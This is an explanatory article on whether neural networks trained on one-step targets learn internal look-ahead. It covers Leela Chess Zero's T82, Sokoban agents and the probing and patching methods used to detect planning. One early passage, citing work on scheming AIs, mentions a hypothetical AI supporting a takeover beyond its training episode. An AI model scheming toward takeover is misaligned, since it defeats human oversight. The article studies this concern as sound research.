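# Learned look-ahead in networks trained on one-step policy targets

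## What look-ahead inside a network means, and how it is detected

Learned look-ahead is computation about later moves or states that a neural network uses to choose its present output, and that it acquired in training rather than from a programmer. Researchers have studied it most closely in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, in agents that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and in language models. Leela's *policy network* takes a state (a chess position) and gives a probability to each possible action. Developers can train such a network on a *one-step target*, which is the right move in the current position. For each position in the training data, the procedure compares the network's output with the right move and adjusts the network's weights to make that move more probable. The network's outputs in later positions don't enter that comparison. This leaves open whether the network computes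 anything about later positions when it chooses a move.

Training on a one-step target does not determine whether a network learns to look ahead. A chess move is often right because of what happens two or three moves later, so a network that works out those later moves will score better on the present one. But a network with enough rules of thumb about the current position could score just as well. Scores based only on outputs cannot distinguish the two, so telling them apart requires examining the network's internals. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) ask whether Leela uses look-ahead or search, or instead relies on simple heuristics or memorised data.

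AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, have their own reason to ask. Some of them hoped that short-sighted training would give short-sighted systems, which would be easier to trust. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, explains the appeal: a system that cares only about reward within a training episode of less than six months gains nothing by supporting a takeover that becomes feasible only after that. If even networks with one-step targets compute ahead, the hope may look naive. There is also a more practical motive. Erik Jenner told Daniel Filan, in Filan's podcast interview *38.3 - Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, that people who worry about catastrophic risk from AI find internal search and planning especially scary, so a general method for detecting them would be useful. (He added that, in hindsight, his own chess work probably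 does little to reduce that risk.)

### Three horizons in one chess puzzle

Whether look-ahead is a problem for people hoping to build short-sighted systems depends on which horizon they mean. Jenner and colleagues use a chess puzzle in which White's only winning move puts a knight on g6, where a black pawn can take it. Black's only reply is to take the knight. White then moves a rook to h4, which is checkmate. Jenner and colleagues count each turn by one player as a move (chess players would call it a half-move, or ply), so the checkmate is the third move. This sequence, the best play for both sides, is the *principal variation*, and h4 is the third move's *target square*, the square on which the piece lands.

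*Look-ahead depth* is how many steps ahead the network computes within its own activations, the numbers its layers produce between input and output. If the network works out the third move, rook to h4, while choosing the first, knight to g6, and its choice depends on the result, its look-ahead reaches the third move. If it picks knight to g6 because similar knight moves tended to be right, it does not look ahead, however long the combination is.

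The *training horizon* is how far into the future an output's consequences affect the training signal. With a one-step target, only the present output counts, so the network gets its score for knight to g6 whether or not anyone plays out the mate. If the developers had instead let the network play whole games and rewarded only wins, the training horizon would run to the end of the game. Carlsmith uses the word "episode" for a similar idea, the unit of time over which training directly pressures a model to optimise. A one-step target can still contain information about the future. For example, the label "knight to g6" may come from a deep analysis that found the mate.

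*Goal horizon* is how far ahead the outcomes lie for which a system would give up something now. In this puzzle, the network gives up nothing by playing knight to g6, even though White loses a knight for a later mate, because that move is the output that scores best in this position. To show a goal horizon beyond the present output, the network would have to choose a move that scores worse now for the sake of something in a later position.

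The same network could therefore compute as far as the third move, have a training horizon of a single output, and have no goal that extends past that output. Carlsmith objects that people move too quickly from the claim that a model wants the kind of reward its training pressures it to maximise to the claim that it wants to maximise reward over all time. That inference gives the model a goal horizon much longer than its training horizon. He also points out that reinforcement learning (training by reward) makes rewarded actions more likely, but that this leaves open what internal objectives, if any, it creates. Findings of look-ahead could lead readers to a different mistake, which is to infer that a network cares about future moves because it computes them.

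### Look-ahead, search and planning

Look-ahead, in the minimal sense, requires a network to compute something about later states or moves, along at least one line of play, and use the result to choose its present move. This requirement is deliberately weak. Jenner told Filan that his team would ideally have found a clear search tree but had to settle for something much broader, that the model represents the moves it is likely to make a little later and uses them to decide what to do now. Quite different procedures fit this description. The network might work back from the attractive mate on h4 to the move that prepares it, or it might evaluate several candidate first moves by the best follow-up to each.

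*Search* is narrower than look-ahead because it requires the network to generate several lines and compare them. A network that follows only the line knight, pawn, rook looks ahead without searching. Jenner and colleagues say they did not test for such comparison. The complete Leela engine does search, but it uses Monte Carlo tree search. This is a program around the network that runs it on many positions and builds a tree of continuations from its outputs. Such *external search* would work even with a network that never looked ahead, so evidence of learned look-ahead has to come from the network on its own.

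*Planning* asks for more again. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set three conditions for it:

1. The agent forms plans, which are sequences of potential future actions.
2. It evaluates these plans by predicting their consequences.
3. The plans influence how it acts.

Bush and colleagues require only that a planning agent somehow predict the consequences of its actions. Reinforcement learning researchers usually also require an explicit world model, a component that predicts how the environment will respond to an action. A *model-free agent* has no such component by definition, so this requirement would rule out the agents in question. Classical AI treats planning as the search for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal state, and Mattar and Lengyel, writing in neuroscience, define it as selecting actions by the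 desirability of their outcomes. Dropping the requirement seems fair, since neither of these definitions mentions a separate world model.

The condition about evaluation is the hardest to test. A researcher can look for a future path in the activations and alter it to see whether behaviour follows, but it is less clear how to observe an evaluation. The most natural sign would be a poor plan that the agent forms and then drops or repairs, and the evidence from Bush and colleagues on this point is mostly a collection of such examples.

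Papers on language models often use "planning" more loosely. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) requires an internal representation of a planned token (a word or piece of a word) or concept. That representation must cause the model both to output the token more than one position later and to write a context in which the token fits. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) requires a representation of the future token to be active at an earlier position and to influence the tokens that lead up to it. Neither definition requires the model to evaluate consequences, so both describe look-ahead that may or may not be planning in the sense of Bush and colleagues.

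### The same move from a stored pattern

All these definitions concern a network's internal computation because its choice of move doesn't show whether it looked ahead. A network trained on thousands of attacks on a trapped king could have weights that favour knight to g6 whenever the rook, pawns and king stand roughly like this. It would output the winning move without computing anything about h4. Jenner and colleagues give the example of the knight fork, an attack on two pieces at once, which is often good and which a network could recognise from its geometry alone.

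The same ambiguity arises with rhyme. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* discusses a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". A model could choose "rabbit" at once and write the second line towards it, or it could write word by word and pick a rhyme only at the last word. Both processes may produce the same line. Stored patterns are also a serious rival explanation, even where a task seems to require an algorithm. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of a chess-playing network, cites work by Nikankin and colleagues, who found that neural networks can do arithmetic with ensembles of heuristics.

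The contrast blurs if a network has stored the whole combination (knight, pawn and rook) as a unit. Recognising how the combination begins would then bring the third move into the activations without any calculation. If the choice of the first move depends on that representation, the network meets the minimal definition of look-ahead, but it remains open whether it calculated the mate or remembered it.

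### Where the information sits

Leela's policy network and most language models are *transformers*. For every position in its input, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, the *residual stream*, which each layer reads and adds to. In a language model the positions are tokens. In Leela they are the 64 squares of the board, which is why one can meaningfully ask what the network stores "on h4". Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the stream after layer ℓ as a running sum (with some rescaling steps left out):

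h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Here h_0 encodes the input, Attn_k is what the attention heads of layer k add, and MLP_k is what the layer's MLP adds, processing each position separately. Because these contributions are summed, a researcher can remove or replace one and run the rest of the network as usual.

An *attention head* moves information between squares. For each pair of squares, it computes a weight from a "query" vector at the receiving square and a "key" vector at the sending square. The weights for each receiving square sum to one, and the head uses them to add a weighted mix of information from the sending squares. A large weight with g6 receiving and h4 sending may be a sign of look-ahead, because it lets information move from the square of the third move to the square of the first. But the weight alone is not enough to determine what information moves or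 whether the network's output depends on it.

The Sokoban agents are recurrent convolutional networks, not transformers, and they update a grid of activations several times before each action. Like the transformers, they keep a short list of numbers for every square of the board, so the methods below also apply to them.

### Probes: what a network contains

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a given fact from a network's activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, scores each possible answer k by multiplying the activations g with a learned vector w_k, and picks the answer with the highest score. After training on many positions with known continuations, a probe might read "h4" from Leela's activations while the network is still choosing its first move. This would show that the activations contain the information in a form the probe can extract.

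A successful probe would not show that the network *uses* the information the probe finds. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the model's future tokens, even though the task doesn't require planning.

A probe may also calculate the future move itself instead of reading it from the network. In a puzzle with one best line, the position determines the third move, so a powerful enough classifier could calculate it from the board alone. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reports the common worry that a complex probe may infer features that the network does not use. Researchers therefore keep their probes small and compare them with baselines. Bush and colleagues train the same probes on the raw board, and Jenner and colleagues train theirs on a copy of Leela with random weights. If the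 baseline does much worse, the trained network must have done much of the computation needed to predict the move. Even so, Jenner told Filan that with only the probe as evidence he would be "pretty worried" about any claim about the mechanism.

When a linear probe fails to find a fact about the future, it shows that the network does not store that fact linearly, but the network may still represent it in another form. For example, Bush and colleagues decoded a Sokoban agent's action several steps ahead only poorly, but they decoded its future path well when they probed square by square.

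### Interventions: what a network uses

To test whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers change its activations and observe the output. *Ablation* removes a component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero. If performance collapses, the component mattered, but the result doesn't show what it was for. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The model's activations carry the language of the sentence, the landmark, and the fact that the sentence is about a location. Zeroing some of them will hurt performance if they matter for *any* of these. Zeroing can also put the network into a state unlike any that occurred in training, in which case the disturbance itself causes part of the damage.

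*Activation patching* is more selective. It replaces an activation with its value from a run on an altered input. Applied to the puzzle above, it would go like this:

1. Make a "corrupted" copy of the position with one small change, such as an extra piece, after which knight to g6 no longer wins.
2. Run the network on the corrupted position and save its activations.
3. Run it on the original position, but overwrite the activations on one square in one layer, say h4, with the saved ones.
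4. Measure how far the probability of knight to g6 falls.

A large fall shows that the patched square held information about *the difference between the two positions*, and that the output needed it.

The direction of copying affects what the test measures. Copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the originals were *necessary*, while copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they *suffice* to restore the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda show that these tests can disagree. Suppose two heads carry the same information about h4 and either is enough. Restoring either one repairs the output, but corrupting only one changes nothing, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that it plays no part. If the output needs both heads, corrupting either one damages it, but restoring only one does not repair it. Real networks contain backup heads, which take over when another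 head fails. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so a modest patching result can hide an important component.

Patching results also depend on how the position is corrupted. If the altered position differs from the original in many ways, patching will flag squares that have nothing to do with later moves. Jenner and colleagues kept only small changes that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the output of a smaller, weaker version of the network. They reasoned that such changes should mostly not affect shallow heuristics. This test is indirect, because a stronger network may simply have better heuristics. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that the choice of metric and of corruption method can change the conclusions, and they suspect that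 some corruptions make results unreliable by making the model behave abnormally. A patching result is also established only for the kind of input tested, so a finding from sharp tactical puzzles may not hold for quiet positions.

Jenner and colleagues measure the effect of an intervention as a *log-odds reduction*. If the network gives the correct move probability p, the move's log-odds are ln(p/(1−p)). At p = 50%, the odds are 1 and the log-odds are 0. Reducing the log-odds by 1.88, a figure from the Leela experiments, lowers the odds to e^(−1.88), or about 0.153, and the probability to 0.153/1.153, or about 13%. The same reduction lowers a probability of 90% to 58%, but lowers 99% only to 94%, so the move is still the network's clear favourite. The log-odds reduction therefore measures how strongly an intervention pushes against a move, but readers also need the starting probability to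 know whether the network would still play it.

*Steering* adds a vector to the activations to push behaviour in a chosen direction. Bush and colleagues take the vectors from their probes. If w_k is the vector for "the agent will never step on this square", they replace the activations g at that square with g + w_k and watch whether the agent takes another route. Successful steering is stronger evidence than a collapse in performance, because almost any crude change to the activations will make a network play badly. A specific change of behaviour that the researcher predicted, and that random vectors rarely produce, is hard to explain unless the representation influences the choice. The chess work lacks a result of this kind. Jenner told Filan that subtracting the probe's direction often spoiled Leela's play, but that arbitrary other changes spoiled it about as much.

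Successfully steering a network does not explain how it works. Barez and colleagues warn that one vector may alter several features or work through a pathway largely unrelated to the network's normal mechanism, and that a direction found on one set of inputs may fail on another.

Interventions can show that the output depends on some representation, but they reveal little about the algorithm that uses it. Jenner described another weakness to Filan. A probe for future moves is obviously about future moves, but someone has to argue that damaging the activations for a certain square amounts to damaging the representation of a future move. A convincing case needs both kinds of evidence from the same place in the network. For example, a probe would read rook to h4 from the activations, and intervening on those activations would make the network give up knight to g6. This would still not show whether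 the network had worked back from the mate or forward from the knight move.

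## What the chess and Sokoban networks were trained to do

How surprising look-ahead is in a network depends on what its training rewarded. Rewards for events thirty steps away directly encourage computing ahead, while a one-step target does so only indirectly. Leela's policy network is close to the one-step case, but its target comes from a search, and another part of the same network learns from the results of whole games. The Sokoban agents were not trained on one-step targets.

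### How tree search makes Leela's target

Nobody writes down the right move for each of Leela's training positions. The moves come from Monte Carlo tree search, the external search that the full engine also uses when it plays. The current position is the *root* of the search tree. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* gives the details. For every legal move a in a position s, the search program stores three numbers:

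- P(s,a), the probability that the policy network gives the move before any search
- N(s,a), the number of times the search has gone through the move (its *visits*)
- Q(s,a), the average value of all the positions evaluated below the move, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win

Each round of search starts at the root and, at every position, follows the move with the highest

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

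where the sum runs over all legal moves b, and c sets how much weight exploration gets. The second term is large for moves that the network rates as probable and that the search has rarely visited. When a round reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once. Its *policy head* (the output layers that choose moves) supplies P for the moves there. Its *value head* (the output layers that judge positions) gives the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. The program passes the win probability minus the loss probability back up the path and flips the sign at every move, because what is good for White is bad for Black. It scores checkmates exactly, without the network.

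The knight sacrifice on g6 shows how a later move can change the average value of the first. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the value head rates the position after knight to g6 at −0.4 for White and the position after Black's capture at −0.5. The third visit reaches the mate on h4, which counts as exactly 1. If the next seven visits also end in the mate, the average for knight to g6 after ten visits is (−0.4 − 0.5 + 8)/10 = 0.71, and the move now gets most of the visits despite its low initial rating.

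### A one-step loss on a target that contains search

When the search stops, the program divides each root move's visits by the total, and these shares become the policy target. Training then reduces the *cross-entropy* between the target π and the network's own probabilities p:

L = −Σ_a π(a) ln p(a)

Suppose the search made 100 visits, spread over three moves:

| Move | Visits | Target π | Network's p | −π ln p |
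|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to g6 | 70 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1.13 |
| A quiet queen move | 20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| A pawn move | 10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.12 |

The loss is 1.39. It would fall to its minimum of about 0.80 if the network's probabilities equalled the shares. It can't reach zero because the target spreads over several moves. The training step changes each move's raw score in proportion to π − p, so it raises the score of knight to g6 by 0.5 units and lowers the other two by 0.3 and 0.2.

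This sum does not include the network's output in any later position. Even if the network would miss the rook move after Black's capture, its loss for knight to g6 stays at 1.39. The position after the capture is a separate training example with its own loss. In this sense, Leela's policy target is one-step.

But the share is 0.70 only because the search reached the mate. A network can therefore predict the visits well by working out the mate, though it could also do so from a stored pattern.

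The search starts from the network's own move probabilities, so a move with a low probability needs a good evaluation before it collects many visits. During self-play, the program adds random noise to the root probabilities to give such moves a chance. It stops searching once further visits would barely change each move's share of the visits. These shares are the training target, and they refine the network's own probabilities with information from the search. The target can still be wrong if the search misses the best move.

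### The signal from the end of the game

The value head's target is much further away: for every position in a training game, it is the final result of that game. If White wins on move 60, the position at move 5 is also labeled "win for White". A value head that gave White a 50% chance there would incur a loss of −ln 0.5, or 0.69, for an event more than a hundred plies (moves by one player) later. Another output head predicts how many moves remain in the game.

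All these heads take their input from the same fifteen transformer layers, so training on the final result helps shape the features the policy head uses to choose a move. If researchers find the third move of a combination represented in the middle of the network, they can't attribute it to the policy loss alone, because information about a forced mate is at least as useful to the value head as to the policy head.

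Leela's value head is scored on how well it predicts a game's result, and its score does not depend on improving that result. Correctly rating a position as lost scores as well as correctly rating one as won. The label describes an outcome that may be many moves away, but training does not score the network on the distant consequences of its output.

The distinction is clearest when the games exist before training begins, as they did for a later Leela network, Leela-CF. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes training this network on a fixed set of self-play games by supervised learning, that is, by matching given answers. Leela-CF's outputs during training therefore could not change the games. The games came from a Leela training run of April 2024, in which a 100-million-parameter transformer searched 600 positions per move.

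It is less certain that T82, the network in which Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead, was also trained by supervised learning on older networks' games. This seems likely, since Leela's developers have found that it works well, but it is an inference. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) noted that T82's training data and protocol were unreported at the time. It also calls T82 a convolutional network, apparently by mistake, since the 768 filters and 15 blocks it lists match the width and depth of the transformer that others describe. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* describes how Leela networks are generally trained and says that "a Leela network" guides the search in the training games, but it doesn't specify whether this was an earlier network.

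Whether T82 helped to generate its own training games makes little difference here. If it did, its outputs influenced which positions and visit counts it later trained on. But the policy loss would still have compared its probabilities with visit shares one position at a time, with no reward for steering the games it later trained on.

The original T82 receives the seven preceding positions along with the current one. For their research, Jenner and colleagues fine-tuned a version that takes only the current position, training it to behave like the original. Any look-ahead in this version presumably comes from the original training.

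### Chess networks with a simpler signal

Leela was trained on a mixture of signals, so it is hard to tell what it learned from each. Ruoss and colleagues trained chess transformers from scratch on simpler signals. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16, a leading engine that relies on search, to evaluate the positions and every legal move in them, with 50 milliseconds per evaluation. This produced about 530 million labelled positions and 15.3 billion labelled moves.

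Most of the labels are win percentages. Stockfish scores positions in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), and the researchers converted a score x to a win percentage using the formula 100/(1 + e^(−0.00368208x)). A one-pawn advantage comes to 59%. They divided the percentage scale into 128 equal bins and trained the network to predict the bin. In one variant, they trained it to predict Stockfish's best move instead. The puzzle scores below are for small versions with 9 million parameters.

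| Target | Input | What the network predicts | How a program gets a move from it | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action value | A position and a move | Win percentage for that move | Rates every legal move and plays the highest | 83.3% |
| State value | A position | Win percentage for the side to move | Tries each legal move and picks the position worst for the opponent | 77.5% |
| Behavioural cloning | A position | Stockfish's best move | Plays the most probable move | 65.7% |

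*Behavioural cloning*, or imitating an expert's choices, has the purest one-step target in this group. Its only loss is −ln p for Stockfish's move, with no value head and no training on the game's final result. Stockfish's search still determines the labels, as Leela's search does for Leela, but a network trained this way would be a cleaner test than Leela of whether a one-step target is enough to produce look-ahead.

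The behavioural cloning network's low score in the table is weak evidence against such targets. The action-value network saw far more labels, because it was trained on all of the roughly thirty legal moves in a position rather than only the best one. When Ruoss and colleagues gave all three networks the same amount of data, the results largely confirmed that this explained the action-value network's lead. They also suspect that behavioural cloning suffers because it shows the network only the expert's choice and nothing about the alternatives. Leela's visit shares do contain some information about the alternatives.

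The largest action-value network, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against humans but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that humans resign lost games and that programs punish tactical mistakes more severely. The network also found every move of the solution in 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. AlphaZero, the DeepMind system on which Leela is modelled, solved 95.6% with 400 rounds of tree search per move, and Stockfish, which supplied the labels, solved 99.8%.

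The claim that these networks play without search needs two qualifications. First, in the state-value variant, the surrounding program tries each legal move and has the network rate the resulting position, which is external look-ahead by one move. Second, in games on Lichess, Stockfish chose among the network's top five moves whenever the network rated all of them above 99% and Stockfish agreed. Ruoss and colleagues added this rule because they had labelled every forced mate as 100%, regardless of its length, so training did not favor quicker mates. In one game, a small version of the network chose a mate in five over a mate in three. Because the network rated each position afresh, it could also switch between winning plans, and it sometimes drew a won game. The puzzle results are therefore a better guide to what the network could do alone.

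That dithering is expected when the target scores outputs one at a time and treats all wins as equal. It doesn't show that the network fails to compute ahead. A network could work out both mates in full and still choose between them more or less at random, because their labels are identical.

The high rating also doesn't show that the network computes ahead. Ruoss and colleagues argue that memorising whole positions can't explain its play, because new games quickly reach positions absent from the training data. They conclude that transformers can learn to approximate Stockfish's search-based evaluations, but a network could do this without searching. The team also varied the number of layers while holding the number of parameters fixed. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with two layers, 40.5% with four, 79.5% with eight and 81.3% with sixteen, and fell slightly with thirty-two. They point out that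 deeper transformers may have room to unroll more steps of an iterative computation, but more layers also allow richer pattern recognition, so the result fits either explanation.

Monroe and colleagues later played Leela-CF against the networks of Ruoss and colleagues. Using only its policy head, with one evaluation per position, Leela-CF reached a rating of 2374, compared with 2299 for the 270-million-parameter network, and needed less than a fiftieth of the computation. It solved slightly fewer puzzles, 93.5% compared with 94.2%. When a program instead used Leela-CF's value head to rate the position after each legal move, it scored higher than the 270-million-parameter network on both measures, at 2466 and 97.2%. A policy trained on visit shares can therefore play very strong chess from a single pass. The networks also differ in architecture and training data, so it is unclear from this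 comparison how much of Leela-CF's performance is due to its training target.

### Sokoban and its rewards

In Sokoban, an agent moves around a small walled grid and must push four boxes onto four marked squares, called targets. It can move up, down, left or right. If it steps into a square that contains a box, the box moves one square in the same direction. The agent cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and a single careless push can make the level unsolvable. Researchers like the game as a test of planning because the harm from a bad move may appear only much later.

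Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, introduced the DRC agent (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), the recurrent network that later researchers examined for plans. They trained it on 900,000 generated levels with these rewards:

- +10 for completing the level
- +1 for pushing a box onto a target
- −1 for pushing a box off a target
- −0.01 for every step

An episode ends after at most 120 steps. Unlike Leela, the agent never receives a right answer. It learns from the *return*, the sum of the rewards that follow an action, with each later reward shrunk by a *discount factor* γ:

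G_t = R_t + γR_{t+1} + γ²R_{t+2} + …

Guez and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.97. They report that discounting this heavily slightly lowered the best performance but made training more stable. A reward about 23 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one. The 10 points for completing a level count as 4.0 when completion is 30 steps away, 1.6 at 60 steps, and 0.5 at 100.

The training method is *actor-critic*. The actor is the policy, which gives each action a probability. The critic is a second output, v, which estimates the return from the current state. After an action, training changes the policy's parameters in the direction

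(g_t − v) ∇ ln π(a_t)

where g_t is an estimate of the return and ∇ ln π(a_t) is the direction that makes the chosen action more probable. If things went better than the critic expected, the action becomes more probable, and if they went worse, less.

### What a push is worth thirty steps later

In a hypothetical level, a box already stands on a target but blocks the only corridor to the last unplaced box. At step 0, the agent can either push the blocking box off its target and solve the level, or leave it there and wander until time runs out.

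Suppose that, if it pushes, it gets the box back onto a target at step 20 and finishes the level at step 30, where it earns 1 for the last box and 10 for completion. The return for the push is

−1 + 0.97²⁰ × 1 + 0.97³⁰ × 11 − 0.20 ≈ −1 + 0.54 + 4.41 − 0.20 = 3.75

where 0.20 is the discounted cost of the steps. The return for leaving the box alone is only the cost of 120 steps, about −0.32. So training favours the push by roughly 4 points, even though its immediate reward is −1.01 and the alternative's is −0.01. With a discount factor of 0, only the immediate rewards would count, and training would favour leaving the box where it is.

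The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how far ahead the training signal reaches. Ignoring step costs, losing 1 point now to gain 10 later is worthwhile only if the gain comes within 75 steps, because after that the discounted gain is worth less than 1 point.

In practice the agent starts learning before the level ends. Guez and colleagues cut its experience into stretches of 20 steps and use the critic's estimate for the return after each stretch. They also blend in estimates from earlier points in the stretch, which this calculation leaves out. In the example, the first 20 steps contribute −1.15. At step 20 the remaining return is about 9.02, which is worth 4.90 at step 0, and −1.15 + 4.90 is again 3.75. This works only once the critic has learned what a nearly solved level is worth. Early in training, when the critic's estimate is near zero, the same push would look like a loss of 1.15.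 The critic has to learn the value of completing a level from later positions back to earlier ones before the actor can learn to make sacrifices.

Later steps can also affect earlier computation through the DRC agent's internal state, which carries over from one step to the next. Training traces errors back through that state for up to 20 steps, so a bad action at step 15 can change what the agent learns to store at step 5. Leela's network carries nothing over from one move to the next, so its training has no equivalent.

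The agents in later interpretability work were trained in much the same way. Bush and colleagues trained theirs on 250 million steps with a set-up they describe as similar to that of Guez and colleagues. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports following Guez and colleagues closely, with the same actor-critic algorithm. The exact rewards and discount may differ from those above, but each agent learns from returns over many steps.

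### Model-free does not mean one-step

The Sokoban agents are model-free, which means only that they have no built-in model or planner. The term does not imply that they are short-sighted, since their rewards lie dozens of steps ahead.

Leela is the reverse case. Its policy loss is one-step, but the search behind its targets uses the rules of chess as an exact model to play out moves that nobody has made. In both training methods, each update changes the probabilities of actions in a single state. The size and direction of the change depend on a search that finishes before the network gives its answer in Leela's case, and on what happens after the agent acts in the Sokoban agent's case. That includes the agent's own later actions, so a good push earns a high return only if the agent goes on to exploit it.

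Guez and colleagues found that their agent solved 99% of unseen levels of ordinary difficulty, while two rival networks with planning-like structure built in solved 84% and 56%. If such an agent turns out to plan, that is evidence that planning can develop without a built-in planner. But training rewarded the agent for outcomes far beyond its next step, so this would not be evidence that planning can develop from a one-step target.

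## Leela's internal representation of its own next move but one

Jenner and colleagues examined whether look-ahead can develop alongside a one-step policy target in T82, the strongest officially supported Leela network when they began. They conclude that in many sharp positions T82 represents the move it would play after the opponent's reply, and that its choice of current move depends on this representation. In the knight sacrifice on g6, the later move is rook to h4.

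T82's developers trained it by supervised learning on tree searches that an earlier model had produced, so T82's own moves did not influence the positions in its training data.

### How T82 scores a move

T82 has about 109 million parameters, roughly as many as the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2. It has 15 layers with 24 attention heads each, 360 in all. Its MLPs are only a third as wide as in a standard transformer of this size, so it relies unusually heavily on attention, which lets any square receive information from any other.

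The input for each square includes the piece on it and a list of the squares that at least one type of piece could reach from there in one move. T82 therefore doesn't have to learn the geometry of the board from scratch.

At the end of the network, the policy head turns the activations of every square into two vectors. One of them, a, describes the square as the start of a move, and the other, b, describes it as the end. The score for a move from square s to square t is

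score(s → t) = a_s · b_t

and a softmax turns the scores of all legal moves into probabilities. The score for knight to g6 thus depends on the final activations of just two squares, the knight's present square and g6. If T82 has worked out something about h4, this can change the knight move's score only if attention carries it to one of those two squares.

Since T82 must store the present move on its source and target squares by the last layer, Jenner and colleagues guessed that it might also store future moves on their squares, earlier in the network. Separate evidence of such storage for the present move comes from a newer Leela network, BT4. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that the information that decides a move gathers on its source and target squares from layer to layer.

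### From 900,000 puzzles to 22,500

Jenner and colleagues do not claim that T82 looks ahead in every position. Human players judge many positions by intuition and calculate only when the tactics require it, so the researchers looked for positions where intuition would probably fail. They started with 900,000 puzzles that Lichess had generated automatically from human games. In each puzzle, only one move keeps the advantage. Lichess also supplies a principal variation for each puzzle, and the researchers used only puzzles where this variation has at least three moves.

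They then filtered the puzzles with two networks, T82 and Little Demon 2, a small Leela network with 390,000 parameters. For the knight sacrifice, the conditions are as follows:

| Move | Little Demon 2's probability | T82's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Knight to g6 | at most 10% | at least 50% |
| Pawn takes knight | at least 50% | no condition |
| Rook to h4 | at most 10% | at least 50% |

The 10% limit removes puzzles that simple patterns can solve. It applies to every move that the player has to find, so it excludes a puzzle with a hard first move and an obvious third one. Lichess also publishes difficulty ratings, but these reflect what human players find hard, which may differ from what is hard for a network.

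The 50% condition on T82 ensures that it solves the puzzle, so the researchers know which line to look for. When T82 fails a puzzle, it may represent any of many wrong continuations. In their preprint, Jenner and colleagues gave a stronger reason for the condition, that a network that fails a puzzle can't be expected to represent the best line at all. They wisely dropped this reason from the conference version, since *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* later reported signs of the best line in thousands of puzzles that T82 gets wrong.

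Requiring that Black have only one good reply makes the third move predictable. If Black had two, White's next move would depend on which one Black chose, and there would be no single square to examine.

About 22,500 puzzles passed, or 2.5% of the original set. (*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* applied the same criteria and got 23,601.) Jenner and colleagues picked the thresholds by looking at a few puzzles, and say that they did not tune them on the results of their experiments. But they did decide to filter with a weak network in response to earlier results. Jenner recalls in an online post that early experiments on unfiltered puzzles gave noisy and often small effects, and that discarding the puzzles the weak network could solve made the results "instantly cleaner". This was not improper, since the team was looking for a mechanism and needed positions in which it operates. However,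 the effect sizes below describe puzzles that the researchers selected partly because the effects were clearer there, so they do not show how often T82 looks ahead.

### Changes that only the stronger network responds to

Activation patching also needs an altered copy of each puzzle. When the team took activations from a random other puzzle, many parts of the network seemed important, which helped little in locating anything. Small changes made by hand, which spoiled the best move for some subtle reason, gave more useful results. The researchers then automated the search for such changes:

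1. They generate a few hundred candidates for each puzzle. A candidate differs from the original by one added pawn, one removed pawn, or one other piece moved to an empty square.
2. They keep a candidate only if T82's probability for the original best move drops below 10%.
3. They discard it if Little Demon 2's log-odds for that move fall by more than 0.2. A fall of 0.2 takes a probability of 5% to about 4.1%. Larger falls often have an obvious cause, such as an enemy pawn that attacks the square where the piece lands.
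4. They discard it if T82's value head rates the altered position as clearly better for the player. Such changes often just make another move extremely good, for example by putting the enemy queen where the player can capture it.
5. From the remaining candidates, they choose the one that changes Little Demon 2's probabilities over all moves the least.

In the knight puzzle, the chosen change is on h6. This square lies on the rook's path from h4 to the black king, so a piece there would block the mate.

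Under these thresholds, T82's probability for the right move falls from at least 50% in the original position to below 10% in the altered one, a drop of at least 2.2 in log-odds. Replacing all of T82's activations with those from the altered position would therefore produce at least this drop in every puzzle. The patching results show how much of it a single square can produce.

The selection probably favours the third move somewhat. If a change spoils the first move directly, the weak network is likely to respond too, so the changes that remain will often spoil something later in the line. Jenner and colleagues intended this, because they wanted to isolate whatever makes T82 better than the weak network. But it means that patching measures how much a square matters when the change affects a later move, which is narrower than its general importance.

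### Patching the square where the rook will land

Jenner and colleagues replaced T82's activations on one square in one layer at a time and measured how far the log-odds of the correct move fell. In the knight puzzle, the most sensitive square is h6 in an early layer, h4 in the middle layers, and g6 in the late layers.

The importance of h6 and g6 follows from the set-up. The original and altered positions differ only on h6, so at first only that square can carry the difference. The score for knight to g6 depends partly on the final activations on g6, so damaging those activations is bound to affect it. But the architecture gives h4 no special role, and the researchers write that its importance surprised them much more.

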